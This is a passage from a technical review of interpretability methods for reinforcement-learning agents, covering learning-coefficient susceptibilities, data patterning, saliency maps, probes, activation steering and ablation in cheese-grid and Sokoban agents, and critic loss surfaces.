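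Elliott and colleagues interpret a positive susceptibility as a sign that a start state makes a component more complex, and a negative one as a sign that it makes the component simpler. This is only a rough guide. They note that the exact LLC cannot change smoothly, so the susceptibility can only describe an effective complexity at a finite nβ. They also omit the change in the observable itself because they take it to be of lower order in nβ, which is not always true. Suppose regret is aw²/2 under the old start distribution and bw²/2 under the new one. For the whole network, the omitted term then exactly cancels the covariance. The effective LLC is 1/2 both before and after the change, but the susceptibility is nonzero whenever a and b differ.

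The formula they use for a component gives a more concrete interpretation:

χ̂ = −mean_C(O ΔG) + mean_C(O) × mean_all(ΔG).

The average mean_C is taken over a chain that moves only the component, and mean_all is taken over a separate chain that moves the whole network. Moving one small layer usually raises regret much less than moving the whole network, in which case the second term dominates. In the toy example, suppose moving only one layer raises regret by 0.01 on average. The second term for B is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, while the first might be about −0.0001. The layer's susceptibility towards B is therefore positive, although the whole network's was negative.

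For a small layer, then, susceptibility mostly indicates how the agent copes from a given start state when the sampler disturbs the whole network. It is high where the agent does worse than average and low where its behaviour is comparatively robust.

### An asymmetry in agents with symmetrical behaviour

Elliott and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every start state in the grid. They measured all six components in ten agents with α = 0.6, at many checkpoints. For larger groups of agents they measured only the second fully connected layer, at fewer checkpoints. These groups included about 100 agents with α = 0.5 and 101 with α = 1, where the cheese is always at a random position. They computed every regret exactly, so the sampler was the only source of noise.

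At the start of phase 3, the agent went to the cheese about equally well from every direction, but its susceptibilities formed two separate clusters. They were low for start states with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, and large and positive for the others. The phase 2 policy already handled the low-susceptibility states, because heading for the corner from there can also lead to the cheese. The researchers suggest that the network kept a simple routine for these states and built a more complicated one for the rest.

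The clusters then moved closer together during phase 3, with the spread of the susceptibilities shrinking by a factor of about seven on average while the policy hardly changed. The directions also became more similar in average regret over the posterior. Both changes fit Elliott and colleagues' earlier explanation that the LLC falls because training finds simpler representations of the same policy.

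This agreement comes partly from the formula. The susceptibility multiplies a component's average regret by a difference in regret from the whole-network chain, so it tends to shrink when either does. The trace of the Hessian does not rely on the sampler, so it gives more independent evidence, but that evidence is mixed. The trace fell during phase 3 in all 28 agents tested with α = 1, but in only 19 of 30 with α = 0.6 and 16 of 30 with α = 0.5.

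An asymmetry also appeared with α = 1, where training favours no direction. The researchers called a direction distinguished if the 99th percentile of its susceptibilities was below the 1st percentile for all diagonal starts. At training step 2,000, 79 per cent of the 101 agents had one or two distinguished directions, and the direction varied between agents. For each of two sets of initial weights, the researchers repeated training with different random episodes, and the same direction became distinguished each time. They caution that their very large batches leave little room for chance during training.

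Changing the training data also changed which direction became distinguished. When 20 per cent of episodes started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese and the rest were uniform, that direction alone became distinguished in 60 of 100 agents. With 30 per cent, this rose to 77 of 100, compared with around 15 per cent of agents under uniform training.

### Removing the streak states

In phase 1, a few start states that the policy could not solve had unexpectedly large susceptibilities and formed thin streaks in the plots. In these states, the mouse started on the top row with the cheese just below the top-left corner, or on the left edge with the cheese just to the right of that corner.

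Elliott and colleagues suspected that these states helped agents reach phase 3, so they removed the states from training. As a control, they trained other agents without the mirror-image states near the bottom-right corner.

| Training | Agents | Reached phase 3 by step 5,000 | Reached phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 105 | 35% | 91% |
| Control states removed | 100 | 37% | 89% |
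| Streak states removed | 100 | 18% | 67% |

The susceptibilities had therefore picked out states that mattered for later training, but this does not require the network to have any special internal structure. A mouse that only moves up and left from the top row ends in the corner next to the cheese, where a single accidental move down earns a reward. The streak states are probably among the easiest places for such a mouse to discover that moving down or right can earn a reward, and the control states lack this advantage.

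### The steering check

To test whether the clusters reflected a real difference in how the networks work, Elliott and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a network's intermediate outputs while it runs. For a mouse in line with the cheese, they did the following:

1. Record a layer's activations, a.
2. Move the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse and record the new activations, a_M.
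3. Restore the cheese, add s(a_M − a) to the activations, and find the smallest s at which the network's preferred action no longer leads towards the cheese.
4. Average this threshold over all suitable positions for each of the four directions.

At s = 1, the layer's output is exactly what it would be with the cheese on the other side. A higher threshold means the agent is harder to steer away from the cheese. For each agent, the researchers subtracted the average threshold of the other directions from the average threshold of the distinguished directions. The table gives the results for the second fully connected layer.

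| Training | When the directions were chosen | When the agents were steered | Agents | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | Early phase 3 | Early phase 3 | 79 | 0.076 |
| α = 1 | Early phase 3 | End of training | 80 | 0.127 |
| α = 1 | End of training | End of training | 67 | 0.024 |
| α = 0.5 | Start of phase 3 | Start of phase 3 | 66 | 0.124 |
| α = 0.5 | End of training | End of training | 41 | 0.254 |

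All the differences except the one of 0.024 are statistically significant. For the early α = 1 agents, distinguished directions were harder to steer in 76 per cent of cases. The effect was similar in the first fully connected layer and the third convolutional block, absent in the second block, and slightly reversed in the first block. So the susceptibilities contain information about how these networks respond to internal changes, but a difference of 0.076 is small given that s = 1 replaces the activations completely.

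With α = 0.5, a simpler rule works almost as well. Starts to the right of the cheese and below it were harder to steer in nearly all agents, including 63 whose susceptibilities had not singled out those starts, where the average difference was still 0.17. When Elliott and colleagues predicted the thresholds of 64 agents at the start of phase 3, whether a direction was right or below explained 25 per cent of the variance on its own, and 28 per cent when they added a susceptibility measured under uniform starts. The researchers regard the cause as unclear, but practice may explain much of the pattern, because whenever the cheese is in the top-left corner, the mouse starts to the right of it, below it, or both.

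Other results count against the idea that the network keeps a simple routine from phase 2. Some α = 0.5 agents skipped phase 2, and their steering differences at the start of phase 3 were larger than those of agents that went through it (0.19 versus 0.11). Agents that had visited phase 2 had more distinct susceptibility clusters at the end of training, but they had also spent less time in phase 3. When agents were compared 6,000 updates after each had entered phase 3, the difference in clusters was not significant.

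The steering difference persisted after the clusters disappeared. By the end of training, only 2 of 97 agents with α = 1 had distinguished directions under the strict test, but the directions distinguished early on were still harder to steer. Elliott and colleagues conclude that steering and susceptibilities may measure different aspects of the asymmetry.

As a second check, they averaged the regret from each direction over samples from the whole-network posterior. Early in phase 3, the rank correlation between these averages and the susceptibilities was 0.77 for agents with α = 1 and 0.87 for those with α = 0.6. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the susceptibility formula includes the same average. They drew new chains for the check, which removes shared sampling noise but not this overlap.

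### Patterning: choosing training data from responses

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. They collect susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row for each observable and one column for each piece of data. A small change dh in the data weights then changes the observables by dμ = χ dh, ignoring constant factors. Given a desired change dμ, the smallest suitable change in the data is

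dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. If no combination of data weights can produce the desired change, it gives the closest available one.

Their clearest test uses sequences of brackets. The network classifies each sequence as properly nested or not, but the training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. As with the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun, only new examples show which rule it learned.

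Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the kinds of sequences that should make each solution more complex. They added more of these to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version. Networks trained on the original data averaged 31 per cent accuracy on the omitted sequences, where a pure counter would get zero. All 100 networks trained on one modified dataset became counters, with an average accuracy of 0.4 per cent. The other modified dataset raised the average to about 50 per cent.

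For the second result, the added sequences were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the estimated LLC fell for both solutions, and more for nesting. This still favoured nesting, but the linear calculation had predicted a different mechanism. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the linear calculation to be accurate.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and this one favoured long or heavily formatted answers. Reweighting its training data improved accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on test pairs where the worse answer had the favoured style. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on pairs where the better answer had that style, so overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the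 experiment used a reward model trained on labelled comparisons, not a policy.

Unlike component LLCs, patterning has not been properly tested on policies. Elliott and colleagues tried it informally in the cheese grid. They calculated which start states should change the separation between the phase 3 clusters and trained agents on the new mixture of start states, but the results were not clear enough to pursue.

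### Limits of the method

Sampler drift is a concern for susceptibilities as well as LLC estimates, especially where the clusters are clearest. In the agent that Elliott and colleagues use as their main illustration, the estimated LLC at the start of phase 3 was 475, which implies an average excess regret more than half that of a mouse that never finds the cheese. At that level of regret, the susceptibilities describe which behaviours survive heavy damage and may reveal little about the surface very close to the trained parameters. The researchers have not systematically tested how much the clusters depend on the sampler's settings.

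For agents with α below 1, the clusters did not appear consistently when the researchers sampled with uniform starts instead of the training start distribution, even though a policy that is optimal for one distribution is also optimal for the other.

Researchers also have to choose which groups of start states to look for. Elliott and colleagues sorted start states by the direction from the cheese to the mouse, which is a natural choice in an open grid but has no obvious equivalent in most environments. With their strict test, they found no distinguished direction in a sample of 20 agents with α = 0.6, but with looser tests they found some in most agents. The steering result held across most of the tests they tried. The largest pattern in the susceptibilities usually accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance, but they could not interpret it in terms of start states.

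The theory behind the method assumes that an optimal policy gets the best possible return in almost every episode. This holds in deterministic environments such as the cheese grid, but not in most games of chance or other tasks with unpredictable outcomes. Murfet is also an author of *Structural Inference*, the policy study and both patterning papers, so agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

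The compute needed for sampling is another obstacle. Elliott and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for sampling, three times as many as for training the agents. In a larger environment, they would also have to estimate each regret by playing episodes, and the noise could easily hide covariances of a few thousandths. With language models, much of this computation is unnecessary when the observable is an ordinary prediction loss, since each sample then needs only a pass over existing text.

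## Checking geometry against what the network computes

A jump in a policy's local learning coefficient (LLC) during training shows that the network has changed, but not how. The network may have begun to encode the position of the cheese, or it may have found a more complicated way to do what it already did. To tell these apart, researchers have to look at the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes to turn an observation into action probabilities. They can check what information the activations contain, alter them and see how the agent's behavior changes, or switch off part of the network. Many of these methods were developed for networks such as image classifiers, whose outputs do not affect their next input.

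### Why a policy needs different tests

Because a policy's actions determine which states it sees, a method may give different results for a skilled agent and a beginner even if their networks process the same state in the same way.

An edit to the activations at one step can also change the observations at later steps. Suppose an edit has an independent 2 per cent chance of changing the chosen action at each step. Over a 64-step episode in the cheese grid, the chance that it changes at least one action is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73 per cent. After the first changed action, the edited agent may be in a different state from the original, so a step-by-step comparison no longer isolates the edit's effect.

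The opposite can happen too. An edit that makes the mouse step away from the cheese has changed an action completely, but the mouse can turn round on the next move and lose only a few hundredths of its return. The effect of an edit therefore has to come from whole episodes, played with and without it from the same starting states:

effect = R(edited policy) − R(original policy).

If the edit is meant to redirect the agent rather than damage it, the better score is how often the agent reaches the new destination. In a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, the result also depends on whether the researcher makes the edit once or at every step.

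### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much blurring, masking or slightly altering that part changes the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used these maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 90 papers, and 40 of them proposed explanations of what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence.

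They then tested three explanations of this kind on agents trained with A2C to play Atari games. They used versions of the games that let them change the game state instead of altering pixels. Blurring part of the screen creates an image that the game could never produce, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how the network plays.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. A gap through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows, which earns a lot of points. The saliency maps highlighted the area around this gap, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the maps should highlight the gap wherever it is. But the highlighting faded when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and became stronger when they moved them to the right. It also did not persist when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

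In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or setting it to random numbers, and recorded 1,000 steps of play. The agents collected different amounts of reward in each case, typically because they died early, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes. The saliency map was therefore correct that the score affected play, but its brightness did not indicate how much harm a particular change would do.

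The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. Moving enemies closer to the player or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also note that their own method of making repeated changes to the game would not work well on agents with a memory.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a simple model that predicts a property of a state, such as the column the cheese is in, from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. A high score on states the probe wasn't trained on shows that the property is easy to read from that layer, but not that the network uses it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that later layers may ignore the information, and that the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property.

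An agent's behaviour creates many such coincidences. For example, on the last step of a successful episode, the cheese is always next to the mouse. A probe trained on those steps could locate the cheese to within about a cell even if the activations contained only the mouse's position.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the best-known early study of probes over the course of training, avoided this problem by using human games. AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself, using a neural network and a search through possible moves. The study gave every checkpoint the same positions from 100,000 human games, so a change in a probe's score could come only from a change in the network. However, human games may contain few of the positions that AlphaZero itself reaches.

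They trained a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints over a million training steps. The concepts included parts of the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and 116 other concepts, such as forks and pins. As controls, they trained one set of probes on the raw board instead of the activations and another set to predict random numbers.

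Probes began to detect many concepts at about 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly. By 64,000 steps, a probe on any layer from the 10th onward accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. A second training run gave very similar results. Some concepts, including threats to pieces, were easiest to detect in an early layer and much harder in later layers, so probing only the last layer would have missed them.

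In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe scored White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish relies on its search to handle exchanges of pieces, while AlphaZero's network apparently has to account for them itself. The probe therefore captured a quantity close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it. McGrath and colleagues say that they measured correlation and that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that accompanies it.

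Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, probed agents on states from the agents' own behaviour. In their environment, ForageWorld, an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 cells, while seeing only a 9 by 11 window. They trained recurrent networks with PPO. Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. At around 20,000 PPO iterations, they abruptly began to travel further, balance food against water more effectively and make many more tools. The reward curves only partly showed these changes. A geometric measure ought to detect this sort of transition, but the researchers located it from behaviour.

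Simmons-Edler and colleagues then tried to predict an agent's past and future positions from its current activations. They trained each probe on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. The probes beat the chance baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future, and they became more accurate as training progressed. The researchers interpret this as evidence of memory and planning.

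That interpretation calls for caution for two reasons. First, the agents were also trained to output their own position. Without this objective, the probes did no better than chance, so reward alone had not produced an encoding that the probes could read. (Removing the objective also made the agents worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.) Second, predicting a future position does not require a plan. An agent at the edge of the arena can only stay there or move inwards, so its current position partly predicts where it will be 50 steps later. The main experiments include no edits to the activations, which would have helped to show whether the agents act on this information.

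### Editing activations

Besides steering, which adds a vector to a layer's activations, researchers use two other edits, *resampling* and *ablation*. Resampling replaces some activations with those the network computed for a different input. Ablation removes the contribution of part of the network, for example by setting its activations to zero.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used steering and resampling on one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at the channels, the researchers identified 11 that were active where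 the cheese was.

To test this, the researchers replaced the activations of the 11 channels with activations from other mazes. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. In 200 mazes, the researchers looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse's most likely move there changed in 40 per cent of mazes when the new activations came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also something else.

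Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

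This score is easy to misread because it adjusts for path length. If the mouse takes the right move with probability 0.647 at every step, the chance that it follows a 20-step path without a mistake is about 1 in 6,000. But the mouse can also arrive after a few wrong turns, so only a count of completed episodes would show how reliable the edit is.

Some of the edits worked in only one direction. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to do so. If the researchers had tested only addition, they would have found no effect.

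### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have combined probes and edits most thoroughly on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents use a recurrent network called a DRC, which processes each observation several times before choosing a move. They are *model-free*, meaning nobody gave them a model of how the game responds to moves or a procedure for searching through future moves.

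*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such an agent plans anyway. It defines two properties for every square of the 8 by 8 board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each property has five values, the four directions and "never".

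These labels describe what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode had ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 of the agent's own episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe read the 32 activations for one square, so it had only 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly, and adding the activations for neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores this information square by square. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved with each round of processing, as they would if the agent were refining a plan.

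A probe also supplies a vector for editing. The weights for "never", for example, point in the direction that makes the probe more likely to predict "never". Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations as follows:

1. At every step, add the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route.
2. Add the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent has made that move.
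3. Let the agent play the level to the end, and count a success only if it solves the level by the long route.

An edit that merely disrupted the agent's behavior would fail the last condition. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length. The table shows the success rates, with standard deviations over five sets of vectors.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
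|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The probe vectors did much better than the random ones, which is strong evidence that the agent's choices depend on what the probes had found. Random vectors succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most conditions, but the large standard deviations mean that some of them worked often and others hardly ever. A control with only one random vector could therefore have produced almost any success rate. The 200 levels of each type are less varied than their number suggests, because they consist of 25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections.

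In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further with another DRC agent by looking for the plan in individual channels, without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers by eye and classed 59 as *path channels*. Each path channel represents one or more directions of movement and is active on the squares from which the agent or a box will later move in one of those directions.

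They checked this classification by ablation. Setting a channel to zero throughout could produce activations that never occurred in training, so they erased only the value that the channel had stored from earlier steps, then let the network recompute the channel from a single observation. This removes any long-term plan but keeps the information about the current board. Ablating the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also ablated random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

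This score is based on complete levels, which suits a policy. The tests of edits instead used 10,000 single moves and counted how often editing the activations made the agent choose a particular alternative move.

| What they edited | Agent made the intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% (± 2.1) |
| Probe vector for box movements | 82.5% (± 2.5) |
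| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% (± 2.1) |
| Probe vector for agent movements | 20.7% (± 0.7) |

The first row is the least surprising because its channels come just before the output. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the other rows that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour without causing it, since a probe also gives weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan. The results for agent movements support this conclusion, but the margins of the two methods overlap for box movements.

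Taufeeque and colleagues' figure of 20.7 per cent is also far below the 90 per cent or more that Bush and colleagues achieved with probe vectors for the agent's route. The two studies used different networks and scoring. They also tested different states, which can determine whether an edit appears to work. Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but their sample included moves where it was. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent had to choose a route to walk.

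Once they had identified the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the algorithm from the network's weights. Some weights start a path at each box and target, others extend it one square at a time, and obstacles contribute negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active after the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression. They found the main mechanisms in four other networks too, so the mechanisms are less likely to be an accident of one training run.

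They also found that the path channels do not appear to encode the length of a path, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Measuring the return could not have revealed whether the agent compares lengths, because an agent that did could have the same regret on ordinary levels.

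Ablation results are harder to interpret in these agents because they act over many steps. The network comes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which reports that it walks in circles at the start of some levels, giving it more time to compute. An ablation that stopped this pacing could lower the share of levels solved without changing the plan itself, so researchers should check for this effect before attributing the drop to damage to the plan.

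### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and hand-labelled channels find only concepts that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that needs no labels. It is trained to turn an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z and then rebuild h from z, with a penalty that keeps most of z at or near zero. Researchers hope that each entry in z will be active in one recognisable kind of situation.

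*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the method to an agent that plays a puzzle game. Its training loss is

‖ĥ − h‖² + c₁‖z‖₁ + c₂‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²,

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation vector, ℓ contains the agent's scores for its possible actions, and ℓ̂ is a prediction of those scores from z. The first two terms are standard. The third, with c₂ = 0.1, encourages z to keep whatever the agent needs to choose its actions, since a small part of h may matter a great deal for behaviour and hardly at all for the reconstruction error. But it also means that z can predict the actions partly because training made it do so, and that is no evidence about how the agent's network works.

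An autoencoder trained only on states from successful episodes may have no features for the states in which the agent fails. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains its autoencoder on both successful and failed episodes recorded from a robot policy.

Rare states remain a problem because the loss is an average. An error in one state out of a thousand barely changes the loss, but that state may decide the episode. One useful check is to replace h with ĥ at every step while the agent plays and measure how much return the agent loses. If the drop is large, the features have left out something important, even if the reconstruction error is small.

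### A cross-check for a geometric transition

These methods can be combined with the geometric ones to test what a transition consists of. The test is more convincing if researchers identify transitions in the LLC curve before they see the probe results, because afterwards they can easily find a bump in the curve to match them.

1. **Locate the transition by geometry.** Estimate the LLC at regular checkpoints with fixed sampler settings, and find an interval where it changes by more than the spread between chains. Repeat the estimates at another nβ to check for drift. Choose one checkpoint before the change and one after it, plus a control pair equally far apart in training where the LLC is steady.
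2. **Collect a shared set of states.** Take equal numbers from episodes played by the old policy and the new one, and show all of them to both networks.
3. **Compare probes.** State in advance which property the network should have begun to encode, then train separate probes on the two checkpoints. Include probes that read the raw observation.
4. **Compare edits.** Build the vectors from each checkpoint's own activations, and use several random vectors of the same length as controls. Score the results on whole episodes from the same starting states.
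5. **Repeat the comparison where the policies agree.** Keep only the states in which the old and new policies give nearly the same action probabilities.

The third step requires care with labels such as "the direction of the next push", which, unlike the position of the cheese, depend on which agent is playing. If the new agent behaves more regularly, its future may be easier to predict even from an unchanged representation.

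The last step is to separate a change in behaviour from a change in computation. For example, in the cheese grid, the phase 2 agent heads for the top-left corner and the phase 3 agent heads for the cheese. Both can take the same path when the cheese lies in the rectangle between the mouse and the corner. There are 66 pairs of rows that put the cheese level with the mouse or closer to the top, and 66 pairs of columns that put it level or closer to the left. Excluding the 121 cases where the mouse and cheese share a cell, that makes 66² − 121 = 4,235 states, or 29 per cent of the total. If the probes or edits give different results for the two networks on these states, a difference in where the agents are heading cannot explain it.

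Edits to the network's activations in these states should be partial, because replacing a whole layer's activations would make the network behave as if the cheese had moved, whatever routine it uses. Changing a few channels, or moving the activations only part of the way toward their replacements, can show how strongly the network depends on the cheese's position in each state.

Researchers have carried out several parts of this procedure, but on different agents. McGrath and colleagues compared probes across checkpoints on a fixed set of positions, without using geometry or edits. Bush and colleagues trained probes at every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, and found that the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well. This links an internal change to a behavioural one, but they did not use geometry to locate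 either change, and they ran their main tests of edits on the fully trained agent.

Elliott and colleagues came closest to joining the two approaches when they steered agents in directions chosen using susceptibilities. They compared the start of phase 3 with the end of training. The agent had already learned to go to the cheese by the start of phase 3, so the comparison does not show what changed when it learned to do so.

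None of these studies makes the fifth step part of its main analysis. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to choose test positions, but the aim was to find complex positions from which to extract new chess concepts. The easiest place to try the step may be late in phase 3 of the cheese grid, where Elliott and colleagues saw the estimated LLC fall while the policy hardly changed. The old and new policies agree in almost every state, so researchers could use nearly all the states. If the network had switched to a simpler representation, researchers should be able to identify the channels it had stopped using, and ablating those channels should hurt the earlier checkpoint more than the later one.

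## Actor-critic agents and language models trained by reinforcement learning

The cheese grid is unusually easy to analyze this way because the mouse has no critic and no store of old experience, a given move always has the same effect, and researchers can calculate regret exactly. Most agents in practical use differ in at least one of these respects.

| What the larger agent has | What breaks | Substitute |
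|---|---|---|
| A critic | Training no longer follows one function, and the critic has a surface of its own | Regret for the policy, and a separate surface with frozen targets for the critic |
| A replay buffer (a store of past moves that training reuses) | The data come from old policies, so their average is not the current policy's regret | New episodes, or importance weights |
| Chance in the environment | Elliott and colleagues' proof that the estimator converges to the LLC no longer applies | None in general; the estimate becomes a purely empirical measure |
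| Too many states for exact regret | Nobody knows where regret is zero, and every estimate is noisy | Sampled returns, compared with the checkpoint's |

Researchers can estimate the policy's LLC even when the agent has a critic, since regret depends only on the actions. In many agents, however, the policy and critic share most of a network. The weights that lead only to the critic's output don't affect regret, so they add nothing to the LLC, and only the pull towards the checkpoint restrains them during sampling. With a pull of 200, each varies with a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07, which can easily ruin the critic. If the sampler uses the critic to reduce gradient noise, its gradients get noisier as the chain runs. Freezing the critic's own weights removes this source of noise.

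Elliott and colleagues define an estimator for replay buffers that accepts episodes from many parameter settings. It gives each stored episode an importance weight based on the policy that played it, so it has the same variance problem as reusing the checkpoint's episodes in a sampler. Buffers also often hold single moves rather than whole episodes, so playing new episodes is usually simpler.

Losing exact regret matters less, because the unknown best return cancels in the LLC estimator. Without exact regret, though, researchers can no longer verify that the checkpoint is close to optimal.

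### Why a critic has no fixed surface

Most critics learn by *bootstrapping*, which means that the target for one state includes the critic's estimate for the next state. Suppose the mouse always walks straight to the cheese. Cell B is next to the cheese and cell A is one move further away, so with γ = 0.98 the true value of B is 1 and the true value of A is 0.98. The critic stores one number for each cell, a for A and b for B, and both start at zero. The target for b is the reward, 1. The target for a is 0.98b, which starts at zero, so a already matches it. Once b reaches 1, the target for a is 0.98, so the squared error in cell A has risen from 0 to 0.96 even though neither a nor the environment has changed.

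The usual update treats the target as a constant, moving a in proportion to 0.98b − a and b in proportion to 1 − b. The first expression changes with b at a rate of 0.98, but the second does not change with a, so by the test that Nota and Thomas applied to REINFORCE, this update is not the gradient of any function. During real training the policy changes too, which alters both the true values and the states the agent visits.

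Many algorithms calculate their targets from an older copy of the critic that they refresh only now and then. Between refreshes the critic really does descend a fixed surface, but each refresh replaces that surface with another. To study one surface, a researcher can freeze a set of states s and targets y_s and use

L(u) = average of (V_u(s) − y_s)².

Fitting the critic to frozen targets is ordinary regression on a fixed dataset. The methods for plots, Hessians and LLC estimates therefore carry over from supervised networks, and a sampler needs no new episodes. But the critic was following different targets before the freeze, so it may not be at a minimum of this loss. Training it further on the frozen targets solves that problem, but the results then describe a slightly different critic.

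Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control*, plot frozen surfaces of this kind for small critics with one hidden layer. Their agents learn to balance a pole on a cart and to control the orientation of a spacecraft. The method has four steps:

1. Record the critic's weights at the end of every training episode.
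2. Use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the weights moved most.
3. Hold fixed the states from the final episode and the targets under the final policy.
4. Calculate the loss on a grid in the plane of those two directions, and draw the path of the recorded weights over it.

Three numbers summarise each surface. Sharpness is the largest rise in loss at a fixed distance from the final weights. Basin area is the size of the region where the loss stays below a threshold. Anisotropy compares the steepest and shallowest curvature in the plane. For comparisons between tasks, the loss is first divided by its interquartile range over the grid (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

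Liu and colleagues report distinct surfaces for stable and unstable learning, but they chose representative runs to illustrate each, so the comparison does not establish how reliably the indices predict failure. The indices also depend on the grid. For a quadratic bowl, doubling the grid's width multiplies the interquartile range by four, which divides the sharpness by four and multiplies the basin area by four. A stretch of the path that runs uphill on the final surface doesn't mean the optimiser failed, because earlier critics were descending other surfaces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their surface does not reproduce the objective of each episode.

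### Curvature and loss of plasticity

After long training on changing targets, a network can become worse at learning new ones, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. Inactive units are one possible cause. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, its incoming weights get no gradient and its outgoing weights have no effect. The loss is then flat in those directions, and training cannot reactivate the unit unless its inputs change.

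Inactive units only partly explain loss of plasticity. Lyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that it often occurred without saturated units and was closely connected to changes in the curvature of the loss surface. In the same year, Lewandowski and colleagues found that networks trained on sequences of image tasks lost directions of curvature as they lost plasticity. This evidence is mainly about supervised losses rather than regret, and the changes in curvature may not cause the loss of plasticity.

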